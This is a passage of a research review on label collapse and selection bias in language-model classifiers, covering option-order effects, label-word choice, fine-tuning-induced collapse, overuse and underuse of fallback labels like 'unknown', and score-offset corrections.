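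Later researchers have disputed this conclusion. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, repeated the shuffling test on 11 models and found it inconclusive, because the change in bias varied widely from model to model. They then replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order and shuffled those. The models were still biased, and the bias changed unpredictably, so the researchers could not tell how much came from each source.

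The removal test has another weakness because it also changes how the model's answer is read. Without letters, GPT-3.5-turbo had to write out a whole option, and for the open models the test compared the probabilities of the full option texts. Some of the drop in bias could come from this change in method.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for legal questions, where position mattered more than the letter. It also provides a check for models that ignore what the options say. If a model chooses position j at a rate qⱼ regardless of content, its accuracy when the correct answer is in position j is also qⱼ. The model always chooses one of the four positions, so these four accuracies add up to 1, however strong the position preference is. When Amazon's Nova Pro saw the options without the questions, its four accuracies added up to 1.085. The researchers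 could not distinguish their average, 0.271, from the chance level of 0.25, so the model's choices reflected position rather than content.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, measured the two effects separately by changing either the letters or the order and counting how often the model still chose the same content. On JudgeBench, which asks a model to pick the better of two responses, the choice stayed the same in 79.0% of cases when the letters changed but in only 45.5% when the order changed. On PreferenceBench, a similar test, the figures were 62.8% and 66.9%, so the letters mattered slightly more. The model was a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had already trained to resist both biases, so these figures measure the bias left after that training and may not reflect the original balance between letters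 and positions.

Label order can also matter in three-way classification. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, asked models whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient, and tried every order of the three labels in the prompt. Reordering the labels changed a label's share of predictions by up to 25 percentage points with Llama 3.1 8B and up to 4 points with Qwen2.5-7B.

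*GYROval* (2026) describes the size of option bias as well established in the literature but its direction as still disputed. The results above suggest that the direction varies with the model and the task. To attribute a preference to a label, a study therefore needs to vary the word, the letter and the position independently. Averaging over several option orders can reduce the bias in the final answers, but it does not identify its source if letters and positions always change together.

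### The same texts with different label words

Most of these studies took their label words from the task, but Guo and Yuan made the words the main variable. Their prompts contain a series of labelled sentences, followed by a new sentence and "Answer:". The sentences come from film reviews or from XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests. The 20 pairs of label words include natural choices, such as positive/negative and safe/unsafe, and arbitrary ones, such as circle/square and wet/dry.

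For ten of the pairs, all opposites, Guo and Yuan reused the film reviews from the positive/negative prompts and replaced only the label words. With fast/slow, for example, favorable reviews are labeled "fast" and unfavorable ones "slow". Since nothing else in the prompt changes, any difference in collapse between these pairs must come from the label words.

The five models have 8 or 9 billion parameters. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B-Base are autoregressive, which means they write one token after another. LLaDA-8B-Base, LLaDA-8B-Instruct and iLLaDA-8B-Base are diffusion language models, which start with blank positions and fill them in over several passes.

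Guo and Yuan used between 4 and 30 examples and put them in four arrangements:

- **Alternating:** the two labels take turns.
- **Grouped:** all the examples with the first label come before all those with the second.
- **Blocked:** the labels alternate in blocks of up to three.
- **Shuffled:** the order is random.

Each condition used 200 new test sentences, although not every model received every combination. When the number of prompt examples is even, both labels appear equally often, so majority label bias cannot explain a collapse.

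The table shows the share of answers that used the first word of each pair when the prompt had eight alternating examples. The correct share is about 0.50.

| Label words | LLaDA-Base | iLLaDA | LLaDA-Instruct | Llama-3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| circle/square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| strong/weak | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| kind/cruel | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
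| positive/negative | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| safe/unsafe | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| true/false | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| yes/no | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Circle/square was the worst pair, with "circle" receiving more than 80% of the answers in 170 of 172 conditions across all models, arrangements and numbers of examples. Strong/weak was the only pair on which all five models continued to work well. Four models collapsed onto "kind" with kind/cruel, but none collapsed with strong/weak, even though the two pairs use the same reviews in the same order.

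Choosing natural label words did not prevent collapse. With positive/negative, the usual labels for film reviews, every model except iLLaDA leaned heavily towards "positive" in the alternating arrangement. Accuracy for three of those models was between 48% and 52%, and Qwen3.5 ranged from 50% to 78%. iLLaDA's accuracy was 87% to 96% across all arrangements with at least four examples.

### When the order of examples matters

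For some pairs, no arrangement helped. iLLaDA always answered "unsafe" in its 51 safe/unsafe conditions with at least four examples. Qwen3.5 answered "safe" at most 3% of the time in each of its 24 conditions.

For other pairs, the order of the examples determined which label the model collapsed onto. When ancient and modern examples alternated, three models answered "ancient" at least 93% of the time. When Guo and Yuan grouped the same examples, all five models favored "modern" and answered "ancient" only 7% to 17% of the time. LLaDA-Instruct switched from "cat" with alternating examples to "dog" with grouped ones.

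Recency bias could explain these two reversals, because "modern" and "dog" were the labels in the second half of the grouped prompts. But it does not explain what happened when Guo and Yuan added one example at a time to an alternating prompt. With an odd number of examples, the prompt ends on the first label and contains one more example of it, so recency bias and majority label bias should both favor that label. Where the models' answers shifted, however, they shifted away from it. With ten or more true/false examples, Llama-3 answered "true" 79% to 91% of the time when the number of examples was even and the last label was "false", but only 28% to 44% of the time when the number was odd and the last label was "true". Guo and Yuan report this pattern but have no explanation for it.

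Adding examples did not reliably help either. With the safe/unsafe labels, more examples gradually made Llama-3's answers more balanced, but iLLaDA and Qwen3.5 stayed fixed on "unsafe". LLaDA-Base was fairly balanced with four alternating examples, leaned towards "unsafe" with eight and switched to "safe" when the number of examples was large and even.

### What predicts the direction of collapse

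Zhao and colleagues estimated a model's preference by replacing the film review with "N/A". After one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. This figure combines the model's own preference for the word with the effect of the two examples. Guo and Yuan later removed the examples and compared the scores of the two label words after the new sentence and "Answer:". They used this comparison to estimate the label prior, which is the model's preference among label words without any examples.

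The models collapsed on 45 of the 100 combinations of model and word pair. In 33 of those 45 (73%), the model collapsed onto the word that had scored higher with no examples in the prompt. This was true in 24 of the 29 cases with a clear preference, meaning odds of more than about 2.7 to 1. When Guo and Yuan also removed the new sentence, leaving only "Answer:", the preferred word matched the word the model collapsed onto in 28 of the 37 cases they could test.

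Word frequency was a poor predictor of which label the models collapsed onto. Guo and Yuan found that when one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, collapsed models favored the more common word in 7 of 14 cases, the rate expected by chance. This differs from the correlation of 0.67 that Zhao and colleagues found, but they studied an older model and 14 topic names. Fourteen cases are also too few to rule out a frequency effect, since the Wilson interval for 7 out of 14 runs from 27% to 73%.

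The number of tokens in each word does not explain the collapse either. Guo and Yuan tried three new pairs in which both words had the same number of tokens. Four models collapsed onto "old" with new/old, and four onto "immoral" with moral/immoral.

The label prior does not reliably predict which label a model will favour once it sees examples, because examples can reverse the preference. Without examples, iLLaDA gave "safe" an average probability of 0.61, but with four or more examples it answered "unsafe" every time. The prior also does not show whether a model will collapse. With the positive/negative labels, iLLaDA and LLaDA-Base both strongly favoured "positive" without examples, at 0.70 and 0.77, but adding examples corrected this only in iLLaDA.

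Replacing the label words in otherwise identical prompts shows that the choice of words can cause collapse. Guo and Yuan also observed that the prior matched the direction of collapse, but they did not change the prior and measure the result. Correcting the scores with an offset showed that a preference shared by all inputs was enough to unbalance the labels, but it did not show how that preference arose in training.

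### Where the preference appears in the network

A language model passes its input through a series of layers and normally computes word probabilities only after the last one. The logit lens applies this final calculation to the intermediate layers, as if the model had stopped there. Guo and Yuan used it on three of the models, with ten word pairs and eight alternating examples. They took 33 readings per model, one before the first layer and one after each of its 32 layers.

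In Llama-3 and iLLaDA, the scores of the two label words stayed almost equal until the last few layers, where a clear difference appeared and peaked between layers 29 and 32. In LLaDA-Base, a large difference was already present before the first layer for circle/square, true/false, safe/unsafe and clean/toxic, but it appeared late for other pairs, including positive/negative.

These readings show the layer where a preference becomes visible, but the preference may originate in an earlier one. The final calculation is designed for the last layer's output, so it could miss the same preference in earlier layers if they represent it differently. To find the cause, researchers would have to alter the activity of particular layers and see whether the collapse disappeared.

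### Four competing labels

Guo and Yuan extended the experiment to AG News, a set of news articles on four topics: world, sports, business and technology. They used 12 sets of four label words. Some sets fitted the topics, and others, such as north/south/east/west, were unrelated to them. They also added two diffusion models, Dream-7B Base and Instruct. They counted a condition as collapsed if one word made up at least 70% of the answers.

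With unrelated label words and at least 12 examples, 219 of 480 conditions (45.6%) collapsed. The two Dream models, which account for 180 of the 480 conditions, never produced any of the four label words, so they could not meet the definition of collapse. Among the other five models' 300 conditions, the rate was 73%. When the label words were north, south, east and west, the three LLaDA-family models chose "west" at least 70% of the time in all 45 of their conditions.

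The natural topic names worked much better for most models. With world/sports/business/technology, LLaDA-Base and Llama-3 never collapsed in 15 conditions each, iLLaDA collapsed once and Qwen3.5 three times, but LLaDA-Instruct collapsed eight times. Label words closer to the topics did not always help. The loosely related set war/victory/profit/discovery produced less severe collapse on average than the sets that named the topics directly.

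The label prior was much less informative with four labels than with two. In 144 of 435 cases (33.1%), the model collapsed onto the word that had scored highest before any examples were given. Chance agreement is 25% with four words and 50% with two, so the raw percentages are not directly comparable. The prior achieved 47% of the possible improvement over chance with two labels, but only 11% with four.

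Different models often had the same initial preference; five of the seven preferred "west", for example. Guo and Yuan suggest that word frequency may explain this, but that fits poorly with their finding that frequency did no better than chance in the two-label experiment. They did not run a three-label version, so it is unclear how well the initial preference would predict collapse on true/false/unknown.

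### How general training changes label bias

Most models people use are trained further after learning to predict text, often to follow instructions. *RBCorr* found that instruction-tuned models usually spread their answers more evenly than the base versions, and that larger models did so more than smaller ones. One exception was Gemma 3 27B, which had the strongest preference for option 1 on inference tasks.

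Guo and Yuan found no such improvement in LLaDA. LLaDA-Instruct is LLaDA-Base with additional chat training, so comparing the two shows the effect of that training. In one set of conditions with 12 blocked examples, the base model collapsed on six of the ten pairs of opposites and the chat model on seven. The gap was wider on AG News when the labels named the topics, with the base model collapsing in 11 of 45 conditions and the chat model in 26.

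iLLaDA collapsed on none of the ten pairs in the same blocked conditions, but it is harder to say why. Its developers trained it from scratch on 12 trillion tokens, compared with 2.3 trillion for LLaDA, and also changed the data and the training procedure. Any of these differences could be responsible.

### Collapse created by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a specific task, can produce a classifier that has collapsed before anyone writes a prompt for it. In *On Semantic Loss Fine-Tuning Approach for Preventing Model Collapse in Causal Reasoning*, Deshmukh and Gupta (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, on yes/no questions about causal diagrams. They trained one version to judge whether a chain of arrows led from one variable to another, and a second to judge whether two variables were independent once the values of certain others were known. Each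 version had 50,000 training examples.

The first model answered "yes" to all 50,000 questions in five test sets, so its accuracy on each set equaled the share of questions whose correct answer was "yes", which ranged from 0.15% to 100%. The second model answered "no" to between 81% and 100% of the questions in each set. Its average accuracy was 73.9%, but its average F1 score for "yes" was 7.6%. On a separate set of 1,000 harder questions, however, it answered "yes" 356 times.

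Deshmukh and Gupta report that ordinary fine-tuning led to collapse in 100% of cases, which here means two models, one for each task. The original model had not collapsed, so the fine-tuning changed its behavior, but two models are too few to show how often this happens or which part of the training was responsible. The researchers point to the uneven proportions of "yes" and "no" in the test sets, but test data cannot influence a model during training, so the relevant proportions would be those in the training data.

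They also trained versions with an additional penalty, called semantic loss. An early version that gave the penalty a small fixed weight still collapsed, but later versions did not. They credit the penalty with teaching the models to respect the structure of the diagram. However, the formulas for the first task suggest otherwise. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log P(correct answer). The additional penalty is −log P("yes") if the diagram contains a path and −log P("no") if it does not. Since "yes" is correct exactly when there is a path, the two quantities are the same, and the total is:

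L = (1 + λ) × cross-entropy loss

In Deshmukh and Gupta's final version, the weight λ rises from 0.05 to 0.30 during training, so the penalty only multiplies the original loss by a number between 1.05 and 1.30. This should make little difference with AdamW, the training algorithm they used, because it adjusts its steps to the typical size of the gradients. Unless the code differed from the published formulas, the improvement probably came from something else, such as random variation between training runs. Finding out would require several runs with and without the penalty. The final version for the first task averaged 70.4% accuracy, barely above the 70.1% of the original model without fine-tuning. They report 81.8% for an earlier stable version with a fixed weight of 0.1, but describe it as weak on branching diagrams.

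*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) trained models to detect imposters in groups of agents discussing chess. About 75% of the validation items were labeled "honest", and four of the ten training runs produced models that always predicted "honest". In these four runs, accuracy stayed equal to the share of "honest" items from the first checkpoint to the last, so the models never learned to detect imposters. Two of the four used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, the largest in the study. The other six runs did not collapse, which suggests that uneven labels alone were not enough to cause it.

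### Training that removes a label

Qiu and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled experiment on fact-checking models. The label "not enough information" (NEI) should apply when the evidence does not settle a claim. Dataset builders have to find or create inconclusive evidence for these examples, and the easiest way is to insert a fixed placeholder stating that there is no evidence. A model can then learn to recognise the placeholder without learning to judge whether real evidence is sufficient.

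The researchers fine-tuned three kinds of text classifier on placeholder data, with five training runs each. All 15 models identified the placeholder perfectly, but none ever predicted NEI (not enough information) when the evidence was a real passage on the right topic that did not settle the claim. Most of the main classifier's errors were claims it wrongly marked as supported.

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on three training sets. Each set had 831 examples, with the same claims and the same number of examples for each label, and only the evidence in the NEI examples differed. The table shows how often each version recognised insufficient evidence in 54 difficult cases checked by human annotators. The results for the fine-tuned versions are averages over five training runs.

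| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Difficult NEI cases recognised |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 96.3% |
| Fine-tuned on placeholders only | 1.1% |
| Fine-tuned on related but insufficient passages | 90.0% |
| Fine-tuned on a mixture of five kinds of evidence | 85.6% |

The fine-tuned versions were trained the same way except for the NEI evidence, so the difference between them must come from that evidence. This is strong evidence of causation for this model and dataset, although 54 cases are too few for precise estimates.

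This failure also differs from collapse onto one label, because the placeholder-trained models still used "supported" and "refuted", and predicted NEI when given the placeholder. Fine-tuning on the mixture largely avoided the failure and brought the model's overall label shares to within 0.2 percentage points of the gold shares.

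## Overuse and underuse of neutral, unknown and other

"Neutral", "unknown" and "other" are fallback labels, meant for inputs that fit none of the definite labels. So is "not enough information", which Qwen2.5-7B almost stopped using after training on placeholders. A model can overuse a fallback label by giving it to inputs that fit a definite label, or underuse it by giving a definite label to inputs that fit none. Recent studies have found strong examples of both.

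### Two meanings of "unknown"

A model might overuse a fallback label for several reasons. The label is defined by the absence of something, so a model that overlooks the evidence for a definite label will tend to choose the fallback. For example, a model that misses the irony in a comment will call it "not sarcastic". Many prompts also tell the model to use the fallback when it is unsure. Training that discourages unsupported claims may also make a model cautious even when the answer is clear.

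Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, separate justified from unjustified use of "unknown". Each of their problems has premises S and a hypothesis H. H is true if S entails H, false if S entails the negation of H, and unknown if S entails neither, so "unknown" is correct only in the last case. If S entails H or its negation and the model still answers "unknown", they call the answer epistemic, because it reflects the model's own uncertainty or instability. Telling justified from epistemic answers requires gold labels, not just counts of the model's answers. The epistemic rate is the fraction of items with a gold label of true or false for which the model answers "unknown".

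Other tasks combine the two meanings in one definition. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning et al., 2026) asked models whether a text was for, against or neutral toward a target, and defined neutral to include texts too ambiguous to classify. The annotation guidelines for *FinNLI* (Magomere, Kochkina et al., 2025), a set of inference problems about company finances, kept the meanings separate. Annotators used "neutral" only in its strict logical sense and marked their confidence as low or high in a separate field.

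### Four models label Bengali comments

Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSoc-4D*, used ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to label more than 58,000 social media comments, mostly in Bengali. The models assigned each comment one of eight topics, a sentiment, and a yes or no for hate speech and for sarcasm. The researchers instructed the models to choose "Other", "Neutral" and "No" in unclear cases. Across the dataset, the models chose "Other" for 51.8% of comments, "Neutral" for 65.3%, "No" for hate speech for 95.4% and "No" for sarcasm for 96.4%. The researchers call this instruction-induced label collapse.

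These shares do not prove collapse, or even overuse. Most comments may well be free of hate speech, and "School is closed today", an example from the guidelines, really is neutral. The shares need a human comparison, which the researchers provide for 500 comments:

| Label | Humans | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 58.2% | 85.4% | 78.0% | 88.2% | 33.8% |
| Neutral | 63.2% | 89.2% | 92.0% | 94.0% | 34.6% |
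| Not hateful | 90.8% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| Not sarcastic | 93.0% | 97.6% | 99.6% | 98.6% | 93.4% |

On the 500 comments they labelled, the human annotators chose "Other" more often than the models did across the whole dataset, and "Neutral" almost as often. The models' overall shares for these two labels therefore don't by themselves show overuse, although the 500 comments were a stratified sample and may differ from the rest. Comparing humans and models on the same comments gives much stronger evidence. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all used both labels more often than the humans did. Grok labelled only 30 comments positive or negative, compared with 184 for the humans. Claude, by contrast, used "Neutral" about half as often as the humans.

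The overuse amounts to collapse only if the labels no longer depend on the text. Pramanik and colleagues do not publish a confusion matrix against the human labels, but they measure agreement between the models on a shared fifth of the dataset. Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for several raters, was 0.56 for sentiment and 0.41 for topic. Models that ignored the comments could not agree this well, so these labels depend on the text. Sarcasm, with a kappa of −0.001, is the closest of the four tasks to collapse. The models nearly always agreed on "No", but only because they all chose it so often, and their few "Yes" labels coincided no more often than chance would predict.

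The abstract reports that the models missed 79% of hateful comments and 75% of sarcastic ones. These figures come from differences between label totals, but they do not match the totals in the main comparison. In that comparison, the models labelled an average of 14 comments hateful and 13.5 sarcastic, while the humans labelled 46 and 35. Even if all the models' "Yes" labels were correct, they missed about 70% of the hateful comments and 61% of the sarcastic ones. The true rates could be higher, because some of those labels may be wrong.

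The bias also affects classifiers trained on the models' labels. On the 500 human-labelled comments, one of these classifiers, RemBERT, had an accuracy of 0.58 and a macro-F1 of 0.09 for topic. Always answering "Other" would give the same scores. For sarcasm, three of the trained classifiers had a macro-F1 of 0.48, the same as always answering "No".

### Did the instructions cause it?

Pramanik and colleagues argue that the instructions caused the bias, since four different models given the same instructions all preferred fallback labels. The prompt gives this some support because, in addition to the default rules, it included an instruction to "prioritize neutral labeling where appropriate".

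But all the models also worked on informal Bengali text and received the comments as a file to fill in, which might encourage default answers. The human annotators followed the same guidelines, including the default rules, and chose the fallback labels far less often than three of the models. The researchers report no run without the default rules, which would test their explanation.

Claude's results are a further problem because it underused "Other" and "Neutral" on the 500 comments with the same instructions. However, the paper describes the four models' label distributions on the larger dataset as extremely similar, which is hard to reconcile with that underuse. Claude's labels on the smaller sample may not be typical of its labels overall.

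The researchers also suggest that safety training makes models less likely to label text as hateful or sarcastic. This might explain some of the missing "Yes" labels, but there is no obvious safety reason to avoid the label "Technology". The humans applied that label to 20 comments, while ChatGPT and Grok each applied it to two and Gemini applied it to four.

### "Unknown" on logic problems with a definite answer

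Logic problems make overuse easier to identify because the premises determine the right label. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 204 problems from FOLIO, a dataset that pairs short stories with translations into logical formulas. The models saw only the formulas and had to return a label without written reasoning, so the results do not show whether they would also default to "unknown" if they wrote out their reasoning.

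About a third of the problems, 69 of 204, had the gold label "unknown". GPT-5.2 answered "unknown" on 57.4% of all problems and Claude on 75.5%. Of the 135 problems with a definite answer, GPT-5.2 labeled 56 (41.5%) "unknown" and Claude labeled 98 (72.6%).

GPT-5.2 overused the label but applied it selectively, since it also answered "unknown" on 88.4% of the problems where that was correct. Claude was much less selective, answering "unknown" on 81.2% of the problems where that was correct and 72.6% of the others, a difference small enough to arise by chance in a sample of this size. Its "unknown" answers were therefore very weak evidence of whether a problem had a definite answer. Claude had still not collapsed, because its definite answers depended on the premises. It gave a definite answer on 37 of the problems whose correct answer was true or false, and 30 of those answers were correct.

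Both models overused "unknown" even though the prompt told them not to choose it because of uncertainty about their own reasoning, and to reserve it for cases where the premises establish neither side. Instructions to use the fallback when unsure therefore cannot explain the overuse. In early trials, Huang and colleagues also found that generally discouraging "unknown" answers did not reliably reduce them, and sometimes caused errors on problems where "unknown" was correct.

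### Asking about the negation as well

Their remedy uses the fact that the label for a hypothesis determines the label for its negation. If H is true then not-H is false, and the reverse, while if H is unknown then so is not-H. The method works as follows:

1. Ask the model to label H and not-H separately. If the two labels are definite and consistent, accept them.
2. If either answer is "unknown", ask that question again. The new prompt requires a model that still answers "unknown" to name the missing fact.
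3. If only one of the two now has a definite label, infer the other from it.
4. If both are still "unknown", ask two yes/no questions: do the premises entail H, and do they entail not-H? One "yes" and one "no" settle the label. Any other combination leaves it as "unknown".
5. If the model gives definite labels that contradict each other, ask it to choose between them.

One hypothesis was that the Picuris Mountains are in Texas. When asked once, GPT-5.2 wrongly answered "false". Under the full procedure, it answered "no" to both entailment questions, so the method correctly returned "unknown".

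The table compares a single question with the full procedure. Coverage is the share of problems that received a definite answer.

| Measure | GPT-5.2, single | GPT-5.2, remedy | Claude, single | Claude, remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.7% | 68.1% | 42.2% | 49.0% |
| Coverage | 42.6% | 46.1% | 24.5% | 41.2% |
| Accuracy of definite answers | 79.3% | 83.0% | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| True/false items called "unknown" | 41.5% | 36.3% | 72.6% | 53.3% |
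| Unknown items called "unknown" | 88.4% | 88.4% | 81.2% | 69.6% |

The method improved GPT-5.2 slightly without lowering its accuracy on problems whose correct answer was "unknown". Claude improved more but did worse on those problems. The method changed 34 of Claude's answers, all from "unknown" to a definite label. Of the new answers, 22 were correct, four were wrong because the correct answer was the opposite label, and eight were wrong because the correct answer was "unknown".

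Even after the remedy, Claude labeled as "unknown" more than half of the problems whose correct answer was true or false. The procedure averaged between four and five model calls per problem. Huang and colleagues did not compare it with asking the original question the same number of times and taking a majority vote, so some of the improvement might come from asking more often.

### Treating a plausible inference as certain

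On *FinNLI*, the main error is the reverse. The premises come from company filings, annual reports and earnings calls, and finance experts labelled 3,304 test pairs. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest macro-F1 of the language models tested, at 78.6%. Magomere and colleagues give its confusion matrix separately for hypotheses written by GPT-4 and by Llama 3.1 70B itself. The model called 209 of the 490 neutral pairs in the first group "entailment", and 195 of the 505 in the second. Combining the two groups gives this matrix:

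| Gold label | Predicted entailment | Predicted contradiction | Predicted neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | 1,253 (92%) | 19 (1%) | 89 (7%) |
| contradiction | 30 (3%) | 828 (87%) | 90 (9%) |
| neutral | 404 (41%) | 83 (8%) | 508 (51%) |

Neutral makes up 30.1% of the gold labels but only 20.8% of the predictions. The rows differ greatly, so this is far from collapse. The model rarely mistakes a definite relation for a neutral one, but it often treats a likely conclusion as a certain one. In one example, the premise says a company's general partner will be "economically prudent", and the hypothesis says it will prioritize cost-effective decisions. The experts chose neutral because being prudent does not guarantee this.

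The way the researchers built the dataset probably makes this error more common than in ordinary text. Language models wrote the hypotheses to fit a requested label, and in the "entailment" ones they often added details that the premise did not support. The experts relabelled those pairs as neutral. They confirmed only 53.6% of the hypotheses that GPT-4 had written as entailments, compared with 75.5% of Llama's. The neutral pairs therefore include many that a language model had already mistaken for entailment. The error rate was slightly higher on GPT-4's hypotheses than on Llama's, so Llama's preference for its own writing does not explain the error.

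Some of the disagreement is also about where one label ends and another begins. Magomere and colleagues reviewed 60 of the model's errors of all kinds and judged 56% to be clear mistakes and 44% to involve ambiguous wording.

### Links between variables that have no direct link

Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, found a similar tendency in questions about cause and effect. They asked 12 models whether one variable directly causes another, and compared the answers with published causal graphs. If A affects B only through a third variable, the correct answer is no. The models wrongly reported a direct link more often when the two variables were related. They did so for 40.0% of indirect pairs and 36.0% of pairs where the cause ran the other way, compared with 28.2% of other pairs with no direct link.

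Four of the models also took a three-way version of the test, with the labels "A causes B", "B causes A" and "no direct edge". They still linked unlinked pairs, even with "no direct edge" available. On Munin1, a medical graph with 186 variables, Phi-4 linked 13.2% of the unlinked pairs, Gemma 4 31B linked 45.2%, Qwen3-4B linked 62.9% and Llama 3.3 70B linked 91.0%. Llama 3.3 also found none of the links that ran from B to A. It may have nearly collapsed onto "A causes B", but confirming this would require its label counts, which Kumar and colleagues do not report.

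The answer options had a large effect on Llama 3.3. Across four graphs, it found only 7.6% of the real links when it answered a yes/no question for each direction, but 79.5% when it chose among three labels. Most of this increase came from reporting more links in general, and its graphs became less accurate overall. Gemma 4 31B found fewer real links with the three labels, dropping from 81.6% to 71.4%. The published graphs used as references may also leave out some real links.

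### A nearly unused "Unknown"

The Global Terrorism Database sorts attacks into types such as bombing, kidnapping and armed assault, and has an "Unknown" category for attacks whose type is unclear. Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, gave six general-purpose models 2,000 event descriptions from the database. Their F1 on "Unknown" was only 0.03 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.07 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.09 for DeepSeek V3.2 and between 0.12 and 0.17 for three smaller models.

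A low F1 could result from either overuse or underuse, and Meher does not report how often the models chose the label. But the F1 itself sets a limit. If a model assigns "Unknown" at random to a share q of events, and the label really applies to a share p, its F1 is:

F1 = 2pq / (p + q)

In the full test set, the share of events labelled "Unknown", p, is about 0.115. If the sample has the same share and the models do no worse than chance, DeepSeek's F1 of 0.09 means it chose "Unknown" for at most about 7% of events (q = 0.074). The limit for Claude Haiku is about 2%, so both models underused the label. Gemma2's F1 of 0.17 gives the loosest limit, about a third of events, so Gemma2 may have overused or underused it.

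The prompt told the models to use "Unknown" for vague or unclear descriptions. According to the paper's appendix, it also included five worked examples, none labeled "Unknown". (The main text says there were no examples.) One example described "unknown assailants" setting fire to a telecommunications tower and was labeled as an attack on infrastructure. These examples could have made the models less likely to use "Unknown".

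Meher suggests a different reason, which is that models cannot tell what the database's coders mean by "Unknown" without seeing labelled cases. Two smaller models fine-tuned on the database had F1 scores of 0.61 and 0.65 on that label, so the descriptions contain usable signs of when the coders chose it. A short instruction was not enough to convey those signs.

### Different directions on the same conversations

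The stance study compares newer models on the same texts with nearly the same definitions. One of its two datasets, from *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (2025), contains 2,584 test items from Chinese social media conversations. GPT-5.6 made 655 errors on it, of which 620 involved "neutral" and 35 confused "favor" with "against". Li and colleagues do not say how many of the 620 were overuse of "neutral" and how many were underuse.

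Their published scores do allow a partial answer. Let G be the number of items with the gold label "neutral", P the number that a model calls neutral, and E the number of its errors that involve neutral. Then:

G + P = E / (1 − F1)

GPT-5.6 made 620 errors on neutral (E), counting both false positives and false negatives, and its F1 on neutral is 0.5867. The number of items whose correct label is neutral (G) plus the number the model labelled neutral (P) is therefore about 1,500, and the model correctly identified 440 neutral items. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, E is 803 and F1 is 0.6489, so G + P is about 2,287, and it correctly identified 742. G is the same for both models. It is at least 742, because DeepSeek correctly identified that many, and at most about 1,060, because G + P is about 1,500 for GPT-5.6 and P is at least 440.

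DeepSeek therefore labelled between 1,227 and 1,545 items neutral, more than the gold labels do for any possible value of G. GPT-5.6 labelled between 440 and 758 items neutral. It almost certainly underused the label, because its count could match G only if DeepSeek had recognised practically every neutral item. The scores are not enough to determine whether Claude Sonnet 5 and the other two prompted models overused or underused the label.

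DeepSeek received one item per request and GPT-5.6 received up to 100, so the difference may not come from the models alone. GPT-5.6's performance on neutral also depended on the dataset. Neutral was its best label on VAST, a set of English texts, with an F1 of 82.1%, but its worst on the Chinese conversations, at 58.7%, even though the definition of neutral was the same in both.

### What predicts the direction

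The wording of the instruction poorly predicts whether a model will overuse or underuse "unknown". Models overused it on logic problems despite being warned against it, and at least two underused it on attack reports despite being invited to use it. The rest of the prompt can still have a decisive effect within one task, as in Ling and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo.

A model family does not have a consistent preference either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 overused "unknown" on logic problems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 underused it on attack reports. Both the model and the task differ, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. It does show that a result for one Claude model on one task is weak evidence about another model on another task.

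The kind of item may better predict whether a model overuses or underuses these labels. Overuse is clearest when a definite answer exists but is hard to find, as with logic problems answered without written reasoning, or irony in informal Bengali. Underuse is common when the text suggests an answer without establishing it, as with a plausible financial inference or two variables related only indirectly. A model that relied on how strongly the text suggested a definite label would make both kinds of error. The higher error rate on indirect causal pairs supports this explanation because the comparison comes from a single study. However, Llama 3.3 went from missing most links to reporting far too many on the same graphs when only the question format changed, so the kind of item cannot be the whole explanation.

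## Correct answers hidden in collapsed scores and how offsets recover them

A model that wrongly answers "unknown" may still have had evidence for the right label, and the scores behind its answer can help show whether it did.

### Evidence plus preference

A simple model splits each label's score into two parts:

score(label, input) = evidence(label, input) + preference(label)

The evidence changes with each input, but the preference is the same for every input under a given prompt, whether it comes from the label words, the examples or training. Scores are usually logarithms of probabilities, so a preference of 1 multiplies a label's odds by about 2.7.

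Suppose the preference is 3 for "unknown" and 0 for the other two labels. Each triple below lists the values for "true", "false" and "unknown" in that order.

| Gold label | Evidence | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 3 | unknown |
| false | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 3 | unknown |
| unknown | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 5 | unknown |

The evidence favors the right label every time, but never by more than 3, so the model always answers "unknown". Subtracting 3 from each "unknown" score recovers all three correct answers. If the evidence had been 0 throughout, the model would have given the same three answers and produced the same confusion matrix, but no subtraction could have helped.

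Zhao and colleagues found a mild case of this in GPT-3. With one sentiment prompt, the model gave most film reviews a high probability of being positive, so the usual cut-off of 50% produced many false positives. A cut-off of 68% would have given 94% accuracy. But finding the best cut-off this way requires gold labels, and people often use a language model because they have none.

The scores alone cannot show how much of a label's lead comes from the model's preference for that label rather than from evidence in the input, because adding 1 to the preference and subtracting 1 from the evidence on every input leaves the scores unchanged. Every correction method therefore has to assume something, such as that each label is right equally often or that all labels should score equally on a meaningless input.

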